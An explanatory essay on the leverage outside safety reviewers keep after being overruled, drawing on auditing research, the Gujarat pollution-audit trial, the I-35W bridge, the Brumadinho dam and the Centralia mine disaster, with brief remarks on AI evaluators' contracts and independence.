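# What influence outside safety reviewers keep after their recommendations are overruled

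## What does it mean to overrule an outside safety reviewer?

An outside safety reviewer is a person or body outside an organisation's management that examines the organisation's safety and reports its findings. Examples include factory inspectors, air-crash investigators, product-testing laboratories and the groups that test new AI models before release. Many of them can only advise, and managers sometimes weigh their advice against cost and delay and carry on as before. An organisation overrules a reviewer when it decides not to follow a recommendation it has received, whether managers state the decision openly or show it by their conduct.

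A reviewer may keep some leverage after being overruled. Leverage is the ability to get an organisation to change when it would prefer not to, so a change that follows a reviewer's advice is not always a sign of it. A manager who buys a new machine at a reviewer's suggestion may have wanted it already, and one who rejects the suggestion in March may buy the machine in June only because the old one broke.

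### Findings, recommendations and the power to stop work

Suppose a packaging plant hires an engineer to examine a hydraulic press. She measures a four-centimetre crack in the frame and advises the plant to stop the press for ten days and replace the frame. The crack is her finding about the press's condition, and her advice on what the plant should do about it is her recommendation.

Professional reviewers distinguish findings from recommendations. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a lesson for government auditors, defines findings as determinations about performance, favourable or unfavourable, and treats recommendations as something auditors add where appropriate. An official of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, told the trade magazine ISHN that a recommendation is "a specific course of action issued to a specific party". That party need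 not be the one the findings concern. *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, blamed the collapse chiefly on an engineering firm's design error. The NTSB sent its recommendations to the federal highway agency and an association of state highway officials, who could change how everyone else checked bridges.

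An organisation can accept a reviewer's finding and reject the recommendation without contradicting itself. Suppose a reviewer finds a crack in a factory press and recommends stopping the press for ten days. Anyone with the right instrument can check the length of the crack, but whether to stop the press also depends on what the lost output would cost, what else might reduce the danger, and how much risk the plant may fairly impose on the people who work beside the machine. The reviewer can be wrong about the crack or about whether to stop the press. *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used "audit risk" for the chance that auditors' findings or recommendations are improper or incomplete.

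Advice also differs from blocking power, the authority to stop an activity until someone resolves a safety objection. The NTSB has no such authority over the organisations it advises. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains that the recipient of an NTSB recommendation need not carry it out, but must formally reply with what it is or is not doing, and why. This duty to respond leaves the decision with the recipient but puts its reasons in writing. A regulator that can order a product recall has much more power.

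Some reviewers fall between the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for high-risk products in the European Union, an accredited outside laboratory, known as a notified body, must review the design and test the product to verify the manufacturer's declaration that it meets the rules. The laboratory cannot give the manufacturer orders, but products must comply to be sold in the EU, so a refusal to verify can keep a product off the market.

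### Five kinds of reviewer

A reviewer's options after being overruled depend largely on who appointed it, who pays it and who reads its report. The usual arrangements are listed below.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Who receives its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspector | A public agency, acting under a law | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The agency and, usually, the organisation it inspected |
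| Accident investigator | The government | Taxpayers | The public, and whoever is best placed to act |
| Hired certifier | The organisation under review | That organisation | That organisation; outsiders may see only a certificate |
| Advisory board | Often the head of the organisation it advises | That organisation, if anyone | The person who appointed it |
| AI evaluator | An AI developer by invitation, or a government for its own institute | Developers, philanthropists or taxpayers | The developer; outsiders see what the contract allows |

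An inspector's right to examine comes from law, so a factory owner cannot end the inspections by disagreeing with the inspector. Accident investigators have similar protection. The US President appoints the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, according to vLex's reference entry *National Transportation Safety Board*. The NTSB directs its recommendations to the organisation best able to act on the problem, public or private, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) it also makes them available to the public. An airline that dislikes the conclusions cannot dismiss the investigators or keep their advice secret. The drawback is that most of this work begins after somebody has been hurt.

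A certifier is a kind of auditor that checks an organisation's claims or practices against a stated standard and gives a conclusion. The organisation it judges is also its customer, which creates a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a severe audit put the consulting income at risk as well as the audit fee. A client can also look for a more lenient firm, a practice known as opinion shopping.

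Advisory boards have a different weakness, because the person who wants the advice picks the advisers. GPO's *GAO Releases New Government Auditing Standards for 2024* describes how the US Comptroller General, who heads GAO, appoints around 25 experts to a council that reviews the government's auditing standards and recommends changes. That council deals with auditing, but many safety boards are appointed the same way. Members often have reputations of their own, so their views carry some weight with people outside the board.

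AI evaluators test AI models or assess developers' claims about risk. Some are non-profit organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research; others are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators almost always worked under confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, that set what they could examine and publish. Developers took part voluntarily, so an evaluator that wanted access to the next model had to stay on good terms with its developer. The paper's contributors, several of whom work for evaluators, warn that this may pressure evaluators to soften their conclusions.

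The word "outside" matters in all five cases. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the FAA let some Boeing employees certify parts on its behalf. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but according to Brundage and colleagues, 39% of them felt that managers were putting improper pressure on them, and 29% worried that they would suffer for raising a safety problem. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected, and put the manufacturer's timetable first.

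### Five ways to overrule

Return to the cracked press. The plant manager now has the engineer's report, and he does not want to stop the machine.

He may reject the recommendation openly, writing back that the crack has not grown since the plant first measured it two years ago, that the press runs at well under its rated load, and that production will continue. The engineer may think he is reckless, but she can ask for the old measurements and check the load. If his reasons are good, she can change her mind.

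Or he follows part of the advice. He keeps the press running but halves its load and has a technician measure the crack every Monday. This compromise may remove most of the danger at a fraction of the cost, or it may leave out the part of the recommendation that mattered. Counting how many of the engineer's suggestions the plant adopted won't show which, because a weekly measurement is worth little if the crack can spread through the frame in an afternoon.

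Overruling is harder to see when the manager accepts a recommendation but doesn't carry it out. He signs it, marks it "agreed" and books the repair for the spring shutdown. In spring a large order comes in and he moves the repair to autumn, then in autumn he moves it again. At some point the delay becomes a refusal, but no letter records when, and a tally of accepted recommendations would still count the engineer's report as a success.

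In the fourth version, the manager signs a contract that commits the plant to full output until December while the engineer is still writing her report. The report arrives a week later; he reads it, finds it persuasive and files it. Strictly, he overrules her when he lets the contract stand, since he cannot reject advice he has not received. In practice, this version differs because nobody weighed the crack against the order while the manager could still easily choose either course. Reviewers who work close to a deadline routinely run this risk. Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment and often get only days.

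Finally, the manager can replace the engineer with another firm and ask it to check the guards and emergency switches but not the frame. The second report is honest and favourable, but it doesn't mention the crack in the frame. Changing reviewers does not prove opinion shopping, since the first engineer may have been slow, expensive or wrong. An outsider would want to know whether the manager also changed the questions and whether the new firm saw the first report.

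### What the reviewer can do next

The engineer has four ways to respond. Each works, if at all, by giving the plant more to lose from refusing or by finding an argument the manager had not considered.

The reviewer can persist by staying in the review and raising the problem again, perhaps with a better measurement or a cheaper repair. She keeps her access to the machine and her working relationship with the manager, but people go on standing next to the press in the meantime. She can also lose credibility, because a manager who hears the same warning every month learns to discount it. Her continued presence may also reassure workers who assume she would leave if the danger were serious.

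Publishing a finding means putting it where workers, customers or journalists can read it. A reviewer may do this without the organisation's approval if her contract gives her a publication right. If it doesn't, she risks being sued and losing the client. Publication can also expose information that should stay private, so many reviewers accept redaction, the removal of specified information before release. Publication is also hard to undo. If the crack she reported turns out to be a scratch in the paint, she has harmed the plant for nothing, and fewer people will read her next warning.

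A reviewer can escalate by taking the rejected finding to someone with power over the organisation, such as its board, its insurer, a large customer or a regulator. GAO does this when it brings matters to Congress as well as making recommendations to the agencies it audits. If the engineer goes over the manager's head, she may breach confidentiality and will probably lose his cooperation. The board may also side with him, which would weaken her objection because he could then say the directors had already considered it.

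A reviewer can withdraw by resigning or refusing to continue, with or without giving public reasons. This keeps her name off a decision she thinks is dangerous. But she loses her fee and her access to the machine, and the manager can replace her with somebody more agreeable. If she leaves quietly, outsiders may not learn that there was a disagreement.

She can combine these options, but the order matters. She can still publish after appealing privately to the board. If she resigns publicly first, she has little left to bargain with and no way to find out whether the crack is growing.

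### Why an accident does not settle who was right

If the press breaks and injures someone, the accident alone does not show that the engineer was right, though she may have been. Almost everyone will still conclude that she was.

The bridge in the NTSB investigation mentioned earlier, which carried the I-35W highway across the Mississippi in Minneapolis, is a good test. It collapsed on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. It had been rated "Structurally Deficient" under the federal system since 1991, and outside consultants had proposed ways to add redundancy, meaning alternative paths for the load if one part failed. The construction magazine ENR reported in 2008 that a law firm reviewing the history for the state legislature had concluded that Minnesota's transport department did not act on this advice after eight years of expert evaluation. One of the consultants, URS, had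 also recommended a new deck, then learned that the department would delay it for 14 to 16 years. The department's commissioner replied that the department met or exceeded federal standards and that safety decisions had never been based on budgets.

The consultants had mainly worried about fatigue, the slow cracking of steel under repeated loads, but NTSB (2008) traced the collapse to gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the beams of a truss. The original designers had made 24 of them about half as thick as they should have been. Weight from earlier alterations, together with the traffic and construction materials on the bridge that day, overloaded them. Investigators considered corrosion and existing cracks as causes and found that neither had played a role, so the collapse does not show that officials ignored a warning about the defect that caused it.

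URS had also changed its advice. According to NTSB's full accident report, URS recommended in July 2006 that the department bolt reinforcing plates to 20 critical members of the truss, and the department set aside $1.5 million for the work. After further analysis, URS concluded that the plating was not necessary. In January 2007 it offered three options, of which it called the second the most cost-efficient: plate all 52 critical members, inspect all 52 for cracks and remove any defects, or do some of each. The department began with inspection, examined about half the members that May and found no significant cracks. The department was due to discuss the results with URS nineteen days after the bridge fell. It therefore hardly overruled URS on the plating, though the deferred deck is a fair example of overruling.

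URS had itself missed the fatal weakness. It assumed that the designers had followed the standard rules for the gusset plates and did not calculate the plates' strength from their actual dimensions. Its 2003 photographs show some of the plates visibly bowed, but nobody at the firm remarked on it. Reinforcing the beams would have left those plates unchanged. Replacing the whole bridge, which the state's own inspectors had called preferable in the long run, would have prevented the collapse, though not for the reasons they gave. The collapse gives more support to the case for redundancy, since NTSB found that the truss had no other path for its load, which made total collapse unavoidable once the plates failed. However, a bridge designed to withstand one cracked beam might still collapse if a joint failed.

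An accident supports a reviewer to the extent that it happened in the way she warned of and her recommendation would have prevented it. Whether the manager was wrong to refuse is a separate question, which depends on what he knew at the time. Similarly, if the engineer had put the chance of a break at one in a hundred, a year without one would not show that she had exaggerated.

Famous cases make this harder because they became known through an accident. The Minneapolis bridge had sixteen years of bad ratings before it collapsed, and people who start from the collapse read those ratings as a prediction of it. In December 2007, about 72,500 American bridges had the same label, 12% of the total. Among steel deck trusses, the same type as the Minneapolis bridge, the share was 31%. The federal highway agency's position was that the label meant a bridge needed maintenance or repair, not that it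 was unsafe. Very few of those bridges appear in the literature on ignored warnings.

Looking only at accidents makes overruled warnings seem more predictive than they are. Suppose 10,000 plants overrule a safety warning and 10,000 similar plants never receive one. Over ten years, 1% of the first group and 0.5% of the second have a serious accident, which makes 100 accidents and 50. The warnings were informative, since the plants that received them had twice the risk. A historian who collects the 150 accidents will find that two thirds followed an overruled warning, yet 99% of the overruled warnings were not followed by a serious accident. A manager deciding whether to stop a press needs to know how often an accident follows a warning, which the historian can't learn from accidents alone.

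The collection also omits warnings that managers heeded, since a press repaired in time causes no accident to investigate. This omission affects estimates of influence as much as estimates of accuracy. After a disaster, organisations often adopt the measure they had refused, and the reviewer looks influential in hindsight even though the accident changed managers' minds.

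## Why would an organisation give way to a reviewer it can ignore?

Refusing a safety recommendation can be worse for an organisation than following it. If a plant manager keeps running a cracked press against an outside engineer's advice, the plant's insurer may find out that she warned him, and she may stop working for the plant. He may therefore stop the press even though he still believes she is wrong about the crack.

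### A simple bargaining model

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not one from the published literature. An organisation complies with a recommendation when

C < qD + W

C is the cost of complying, minus any benefit the organisation itself expects from the change. The variable q is the chance that someone able to act learns of the rejection, and D is the loss that would follow, such as a fine, a cancelled contract or a higher insurance premium. W is what the organisation would lose if the reviewer left.

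Suppose that stopping the press would cost the plant $30,000. Refusing to stop it would mean spending $5,000 to replace the engineer, and the plant would lose another $100,000 if the insurer learned of the refusal. Let q be the probability that the insurer finds out. At q = 0.2, refusing costs an average of 0.2 × $100,000 + $5,000 = $25,000, which is less than the cost of stopping, so the manager rejects the advice. At q = 0.4, refusing costs $45,000 on average and he complies. He is indifferent at q = 0.25, where both choices cost $30,000.

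The crack is the same length in each case and the engineer's argument is no better, so she has more leverage at q = 0.4 only because the insurer is more likely to hear about the refusal. Persuasion works differently, by lowering C. If she convinces the manager that the press will probably break within a month, he will count the avoided accident as a benefit of the repair, and he may stop the press even if nobody else would know.

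Because q and D are multiplied together, a high value of one has little effect if the other is low. A report that every newspaper prints has q close to 1, but if no reader can impose a loss of more than 10, the plant loses at most 15 by refusing. A regulator that could close the plant has no effect on the manager's decision if he is sure it will never find out.

The formula also treats the organisation as one person who receives all the gains and bears all the losses. In practice, the manager's bonus may depend on this quarter's output, while a fine would fall on the shareholders two years later, after he has moved to another job. If he expects to bear only 20 of the 100 himself, he will refuse even when discovery is certain, because 20 + 5 is less than 30. The board would bear more of the loss, so the engineer has a reason to appeal to it. The manager also acts on his own estimate of q,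 which may be badly wrong.

### Easy replacements and empty threats

W depends on how hard the reviewer is to replace. Suppose the insurer has a 27% chance of finding out and W is 5. Refusing then costs the plant 27 + 5 = 32, and the manager complies. If a rival firm can start next week for the same fee, W falls to zero, so refusing costs 27 and the manager keeps the press running.

A replacement can also lower q, because an insurer that receives a clean report from the new firm has no reason to ask about the old one. W can be negative if the new firm is cheaper and quicker to sign. Rules that make a company disclose why its financial auditor left have the opposite effect, since they make it harder to replace the auditor quietly.

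The engineer might try to raise q herself by threatening to tell the insurer. Suppose the threat would raise q from 0.2 to 0.4 if the manager believed it, enough to change his mind. But telling the insurer would cost her 12 in future fees from the plant, and she values the gains, including a safer factory and a reputation for firmness, at 8. Carrying out the threat would leave her 4 worse off. A manager who knows this will ignore the threat, and q stays at 0.2.

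The reviewer can make her threat to speak up believable by changing her incentives before the dispute starts. A professional rule that fined her 6 for staying silent would be enough, because speaking up would cost her 12 but bring her 8 and spare her the fine. A large client list can have the same effect. A reviewer with fifty clients may accept a loss on one so that the other forty-nine take her seriously, although some of them may start looking for a more obliging reviewer.

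The economist Albert Hirschman described a related choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A reviewer's exit works through W. Her voice lowers C when she persuades the manager, and raises q when she complains to somebody outside. Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave, but that people who can leave easily have less reason to complain. He thought loyalty keeps people from leaving too soon and gives their complaints time to work.

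Hirschman gave the example of the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries. The railway could rely on public money, so it hardly missed their business, and it no longer had to listen to their complaints. A plant's managers may be just as relieved when their strictest reviewer leaves. Reviewers are in a weaker position than those customers, who at least took some revenue with them. A reviewer who leaves withdraws only her services, which matter to the plant if it needs her signature and cannot easily get someone else's.

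### Auditors who need next year's fee

Financial auditing shows why speaking up can cost a reviewer money. In *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation*, DeAngelo (1981) explains that an auditor has to learn how a new client's business works, so the first audit costs more to carry out than later ones. Firms competing for the client bid below cost for the first year, a practice called low balling, because they expect to recover the loss from later fees.

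Suppose the first audit costs the auditor 70 and each later one costs 50. After the first year, she can charge 60 a year without losing the client, because a rival would have to learn the client's business from scratch. If she expects to keep the client for three more years, she expects a surplus of 30, and competition will push her first-year bid down to about 40. If the client dismisses her after one year for a harsh opinion, she does not earn that surplus.

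Regulators had worried that low balling, or bidding cheaply for the first year's audit, compromised auditors. DeAngelo thought the surplus an auditor still expects to earn might sway her, but the first-year loss would not. By the time she writes her opinion, she has already lost the first 30 and cannot recover it. If a regulator banned low balling, she would charge 70 in the first year and still have 30 to lose from a dismissal.

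In DeAngelo's account, the auditor also has some leverage, because a client that dismisses her has to start again with a firm that doesn't know its books. Who gives way depends on which side has more to lose, so an auditor who earns half her income from one client is in a weak position. Critics raise a similar concern about commercial ties between AI companies and the evaluators that test their models.

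An auditor's other clients give her a reason to be strict, since she could lose them all after a scandal at one company. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested whether auditors go easier on their larger clients and found evidence of the reverse. Among companies at risk of failing, the larger ones were more likely to receive a going-concern report, in which the auditor warns that the company may not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accounting accruals, the entries that give managers the most room to adjust reported profits. This suggests that auditors feared damage to their reputations more than the loss of a big fee. But these were financial auditors, whom investors can sue, and a safety consultant with a confidential contract has less to fear from writing a lenient report.

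### Do clients shop for opinions?

It is hard to tell whether companies change auditors to get better opinions. Many companies that switch are in financial trouble and get bad opinions from the new firm too, so a simple before-and-after comparison can make switching look unhelpful. A more useful comparison would be between the new opinion and the one the old auditor would have given, but nobody can observe the latter.

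Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, studied whether UK companies avoid unfavourable audit opinions through their decisions to keep or replace their auditors. He used a statistical model to predict how likely each company was to receive an unfavourable opinion from its existing auditor and from a new one, then compared the predictions with the companies' decisions. According to the model, companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision. Lennox concluded that companies do shop for opinions successfully, some by switching auditors and others by keeping the one they have.

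In a later paper, *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), Lennox applied the method to US companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. Those dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than the rest, which fits with managers reacting to an opinion they expected. If the estimate is right, most dismissals had other motives, so a change of auditor alone is weak evidence of opinion shopping.

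Other researchers have found the same pattern in some places but not in others. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies and found that companies got better opinions by changing audit firm, but not by changing the partner in charge within the same firm. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* looked at opinions on companies' internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. It found that clients succeeded in shopping for clean opinions, mainly where audit firms competed hard for business. The bargaining model would predict this, since competition among reviewers lowers W.

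The evidence rests on predictions of opinions that nobody wrote, so it is only as good as the statistical model behind them. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) described earlier findings on whether opinion shopping succeeds as mixed. A more favourable opinion may also be the more accurate one. The Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* reports that companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm received better going-concern opinions. The researchers thought these companies were mostly looking for auditors with the right expertise and were less interested in hiding bad news.

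### Taking the choice of auditor away from the plant

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the auditors' incentives and separately measured the plants' actual emissions. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. An auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's emissions and recommend ways to control them.

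Almost nobody trusted the audits, although the formal safeguards were strict. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

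The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
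- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

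To check the old system's audits, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to a sample of plants still under the old rules, without telling the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a plant that barely passes attracts less suspicion than one that passes easily.

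Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points, and the pollution readings they reported were 50% to 70% higher. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules, they still found more honest reporting at the plants that could not dismiss their auditors.

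Plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a separate survey of both groups, about six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

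The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered, or whether one of them, such as the central fund, would work alone, because every plant under the new rules got all four together. Most of the effect might have come from random assignment, the back-checks or the better pay. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the random comparison that accuracy pay helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks do little if a plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency, and a plant can undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody checks the readings.

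In the bargaining model, the new rules mainly raised q, the chance that someone who could act would learn the truth. D was already substantial. The researchers linked 8,627 inspections of the sample plants from 2008 to 2011 to 4,269 actions by the regulator, which ranged from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. The trial did not test what honest auditors achieve without a regulator that can penalise plants. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no audit report, which was not significantly different from the share under the old rules. Some of these plants had closed, and the regulator had earlier judged others exempt, but some chose to risk a penalty, which could be as severe as closure.

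### The Brumadinho dam

The companies that certify mining dams in Brazil had the same basic arrangement as the Gujarat auditors before the trial. The mine owner chose and paid them, and the regulator relied on what they signed.

Mines often store their wet waste, known as tailings, behind dams. One of these dams failed suddenly at about 12:28 p.m. on 25 January 2019, at the Córrego do Feijão iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, in the state of Minas Gerais (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019, *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*). The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron-ore producers, and its collapse killed 270 people.

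Mine owners had to file regular declarations with the federal mining agency stating whether each dam was stable. Engineers judge this partly by the factor of safety, the ratio of the forces holding a dam together to the forces acting to break it. A factor above 1 means that the dam is standing for now. Rules and good practice call for a higher minimum, from 1.1 to 1.6 depending on the conditions, according to the *Relatório Final* of the Controladoria-Geral da União, Brazil's federal comptroller. The report comes from an anti-corruption case against Vale.

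Tractebel, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, audited the dam until March 2018. It had previously approved the dam, signing stability declarations in December 2017 and March 2018, according to the rapporteur of a Senate inquiry at a hearing recorded in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2019). Prosecutors later said, citing unnamed witnesses, that Tractebel had refused to certify the dam as safe. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* reports that, according to the prosecutors, Vale then told the firm it would no longer ask it for regular inspections, because the two disagreed about the criteria for judging safety.

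The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, took over. It calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 for the undrained condition, in which water cannot drain from the dam fast enough when the load changes. The Senate rapporteur said a panel of experts had recommended a minimum of 1.3. TÜV SÜD nevertheless certified the dam as stable in June 2018 and again that September. The comptroller's officials accused both companies of knowing that best practice did not allow a declaration of stability at 1.09. They listed Tractebel's replacement as part of the evidence for fraud and recommended holding Vale liable.

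The rapporteur said TÜV SÜD had also made recommendations, first advising Vale to install deep drains to lower the water level in the dam. An incident during the installation in June 2018 halted the work, and the firm then advised using wells instead. By September, he said, nothing had come of that advice, but TÜV SÜD certified the dam anyway. If this is correct, Vale overruled the firm that certified the dam as well as replacing the one that would not. TÜV SÜD could have made its September signature conditional on the wells, but once it had signed, it had nothing left that Vale needed.

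The rapporteur also said that one of TÜV SÜD's engineers had told police he felt pressured by a Vale manager to sign. When the rapporteur asked him at the hearing to confirm this, the engineer used his right to remain silent. Prosecutors alleged that Vale's geotechnical unit had replaced reluctant auditors more than once, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Vale had set up the unit to improve safety after an earlier deadly dam collapse in 2015.

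Vale disputed much of this. Its executives apologised for the disaster but said that the company's installations met the highest industry standards. In the comptroller's case, Vale argued that it and Tractebel had decided on the handover together and that Tractebel had seen nothing odd in it, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' account. Vale also said that a firm of TÜV SÜD's size and reputation was unlikely to have knowingly endorsed something wrong, and that an independent panel of experts had approved the firm's studies. It denied that TÜV SÜD had a conflict of interest, since the questions were technical, and said that any improper financial interest would have given the firm a reason to withhold the declaration.

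TÜV SÜD expressed condolences but did not accept responsibility or offer compensation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. Munich prosecutors said in May 2026 that they expected to finish their investigation by the end of the year or in early 2027.

A committee appointed by Vale's own board also criticised the company, reporting in 2020 that it had had information pointing to the dam's fragility since 2003 and had taken only limited and ineffective steps. Vale's general counsel replied that the report contained "no new facts, nor surprises", according to Engineering News' *Vale says 'no new facts' in internal report on deadly dam disaster* (2020). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, alleged that Vale had manipulated dam safety audits and obtained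 fraudulent stability certificates from 2016 onwards. The SEC (2023) announced that Vale had agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the charges, but a settlement is not a court finding that the allegations were true.

If the prosecutors are right about why Tractebel left, the case fits the bargaining model closely. W was small because another firm was available, so Tractebel had little leverage over Vale by refusing to sign. The replacement also kept q low, because the regulator received a positive declaration where it might have received a negative one. Vale's defence bears on D. The company argued that a negative declaration was only one of 21 items the mining agency used to decide which dams to inspect first. If so, even an honest declaration might have had limited consequences.

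Nobody has established that the dam would have held, or that more people would have lived, if Tractebel had stayed. The comptroller's officials considered whether the declarations were fraudulent, and noted that the same question would have arisen if the dam were still standing. They said they would not decide whether Vale's conduct led to the collapse or whether anyone could have prevented it.

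## What happened when safety inspectors could only warn?

The firms that certified the Brumadinho dam could withhold signatures that Vale needed. Many government inspectors have less leverage. A mine or factory can't dismiss them, but when they find a deadly hazard, they may only be able to report it. People who could only report hazards gave warnings before an explosion in an Illinois coal mine in 1947, an airliner crash near Paris in 1974 and the implosion of a tourist submersible in 2023. These cases are famous because people died, so they can show how warnings fail but not how often they fail.

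### The Centralia mine

Coal dust can turn a small explosion into a very large one. A blast in one tunnel shakes dust off the floor and walls, the flame ignites it, and the burning cloud shakes loose more dust farther on. Mine operators control the hazard by clearing the dust away or covering it with powdered rock, which does not burn.

Driscoll Scanlan, who inspected the Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine for the state of Illinois, found far too much dust there. He warned Robert Medill, director of the state's Department of Mines and Minerals, several times that the dust could explode unless the company removed it, and he asked Medill to close the mine. After the disaster, Scanlan told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, in *Last of 111 Miners' Bodies Found, Are Being Removed*, that Medill had replied that they would "have to take that chance". This is Scanlan's account of the exchange, but the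 mine did stay open.

The company could have cleaned up the mine without an order. Instead, it paid small fines because they cost less than the repairs, according to *This Day in Labor History* (2015) on the history blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

On 3 March 1946, four officials of the miners' local union wrote to Medill's superior, Governor Dwight Green, asking him "to please save our lives" by making the department enforce the law. According to the Illinois Times, they told him they feared a dust explosion like recent ones in Kentucky and West Virginia. Green could presumably have ordered Medill to act, but a year later the dust was still there.

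Federal inspectors also visited the mine twice in the six months before the explosion, the second time only five days before it, and found serious violations both times. The federal government was formally running the mine, because it had taken over the country's soft-coal mines during a labour dispute in 1946. The Mine Safety Training Repository records that the Coal Mines Administration was operating No. 5 under a federal safety code. The Secretary of the Interior headed both that agency and the department that employed the inspectors.

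The mine exploded on 25 March 1947, near the end of a shift, while workers were lighting explosive charges to break up the coal. Of the 142 men in the mine, 111 died, according to Mythic Mississippi's *Centralia memorials*. Accumulated dust spread the blast. The dust buildup and the way the men set off the charges both violated state law and the federal code. Three of the four men who had signed the letter to the governor were among the dead. Families waited for news in the miners' washhouse, where one of Scanlan's inspection notices hung on the wall.

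Some newspaper columnists blamed John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, because he had received copies of the inspector's report. In testimony reproduced in Past Daily's *April 3, 1947*, Lewis answered that his union had shut the mines for 17 days the previous winter while seeking an agreement with better safety terms. A court had ordered the union to end the strike and fined it. Lewis was defending himself, and safety was only one issue in the dispute, but he identified a problem with relying on publicity, since the union had read the warning but the courts had restricted its main way of acting on it.

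### From a right of entry to a power of closure

More than 2,000 coal miners a year died in the decade before 1910, when Congress set up the Bureau of Mines to study the problem. The bureau had no right to inspect mines until 1941, when a new law let federal inspectors enter coal mines and gather information, which the bureau could publish. Forbes (1954) explains in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* that the law gave inspectors no power to require compliance with their recommendations.

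After the Centralia explosion, Congress passed the first federal safety standards for soft-coal mines. The 1947 law required inspectors to notify the operator and the state mining agency of violations, but the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) notes that it contained no means of enforcement and expired after a year. The law would have done little at Centralia, because the state agency already knew about the dust. A federal notice would have gone to the same department that had rejected Scanlan's warnings.

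In December 1951, an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine, about 40 miles from Centralia, killed 119 men. Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act the following July. For the first time, federal inspectors who found an imminent danger could issue a withdrawal order, which required miners to leave the mine. They could also issue one when an operator failed to correct certain less serious violations, according to MSHA's *Legislative History*. Operators that defied an order or kept inspectors out faced civil penalties.

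The new power had large gaps. The law exempted surface mines and any mine with fewer than 15 workers. It also set no fines for breaking the safety standards themselves, as MSHA's *1952* (2015) points out. An operator could let dust build up, wait for an inspector to notice, clean the mine in time to avoid a closure and pay no penalty.

The death figures don't clearly show whether the power to close mines saved lives. Federal counts put deaths in coal mines at about 1,270 in 1941, 550 in 1952 and 295 in 1961. But the number of miners also fell, from about 547,000 to 401,000 and then to 168,000, as machines replaced workers and customers switched to other fuels. Deaths per thousand miners fell from 2.3 in 1941 to 1.4 in 1952, while federal inspectors could only warn, but were up to 1.8 in 1961, nine years after inspectors gained the power to close mines.

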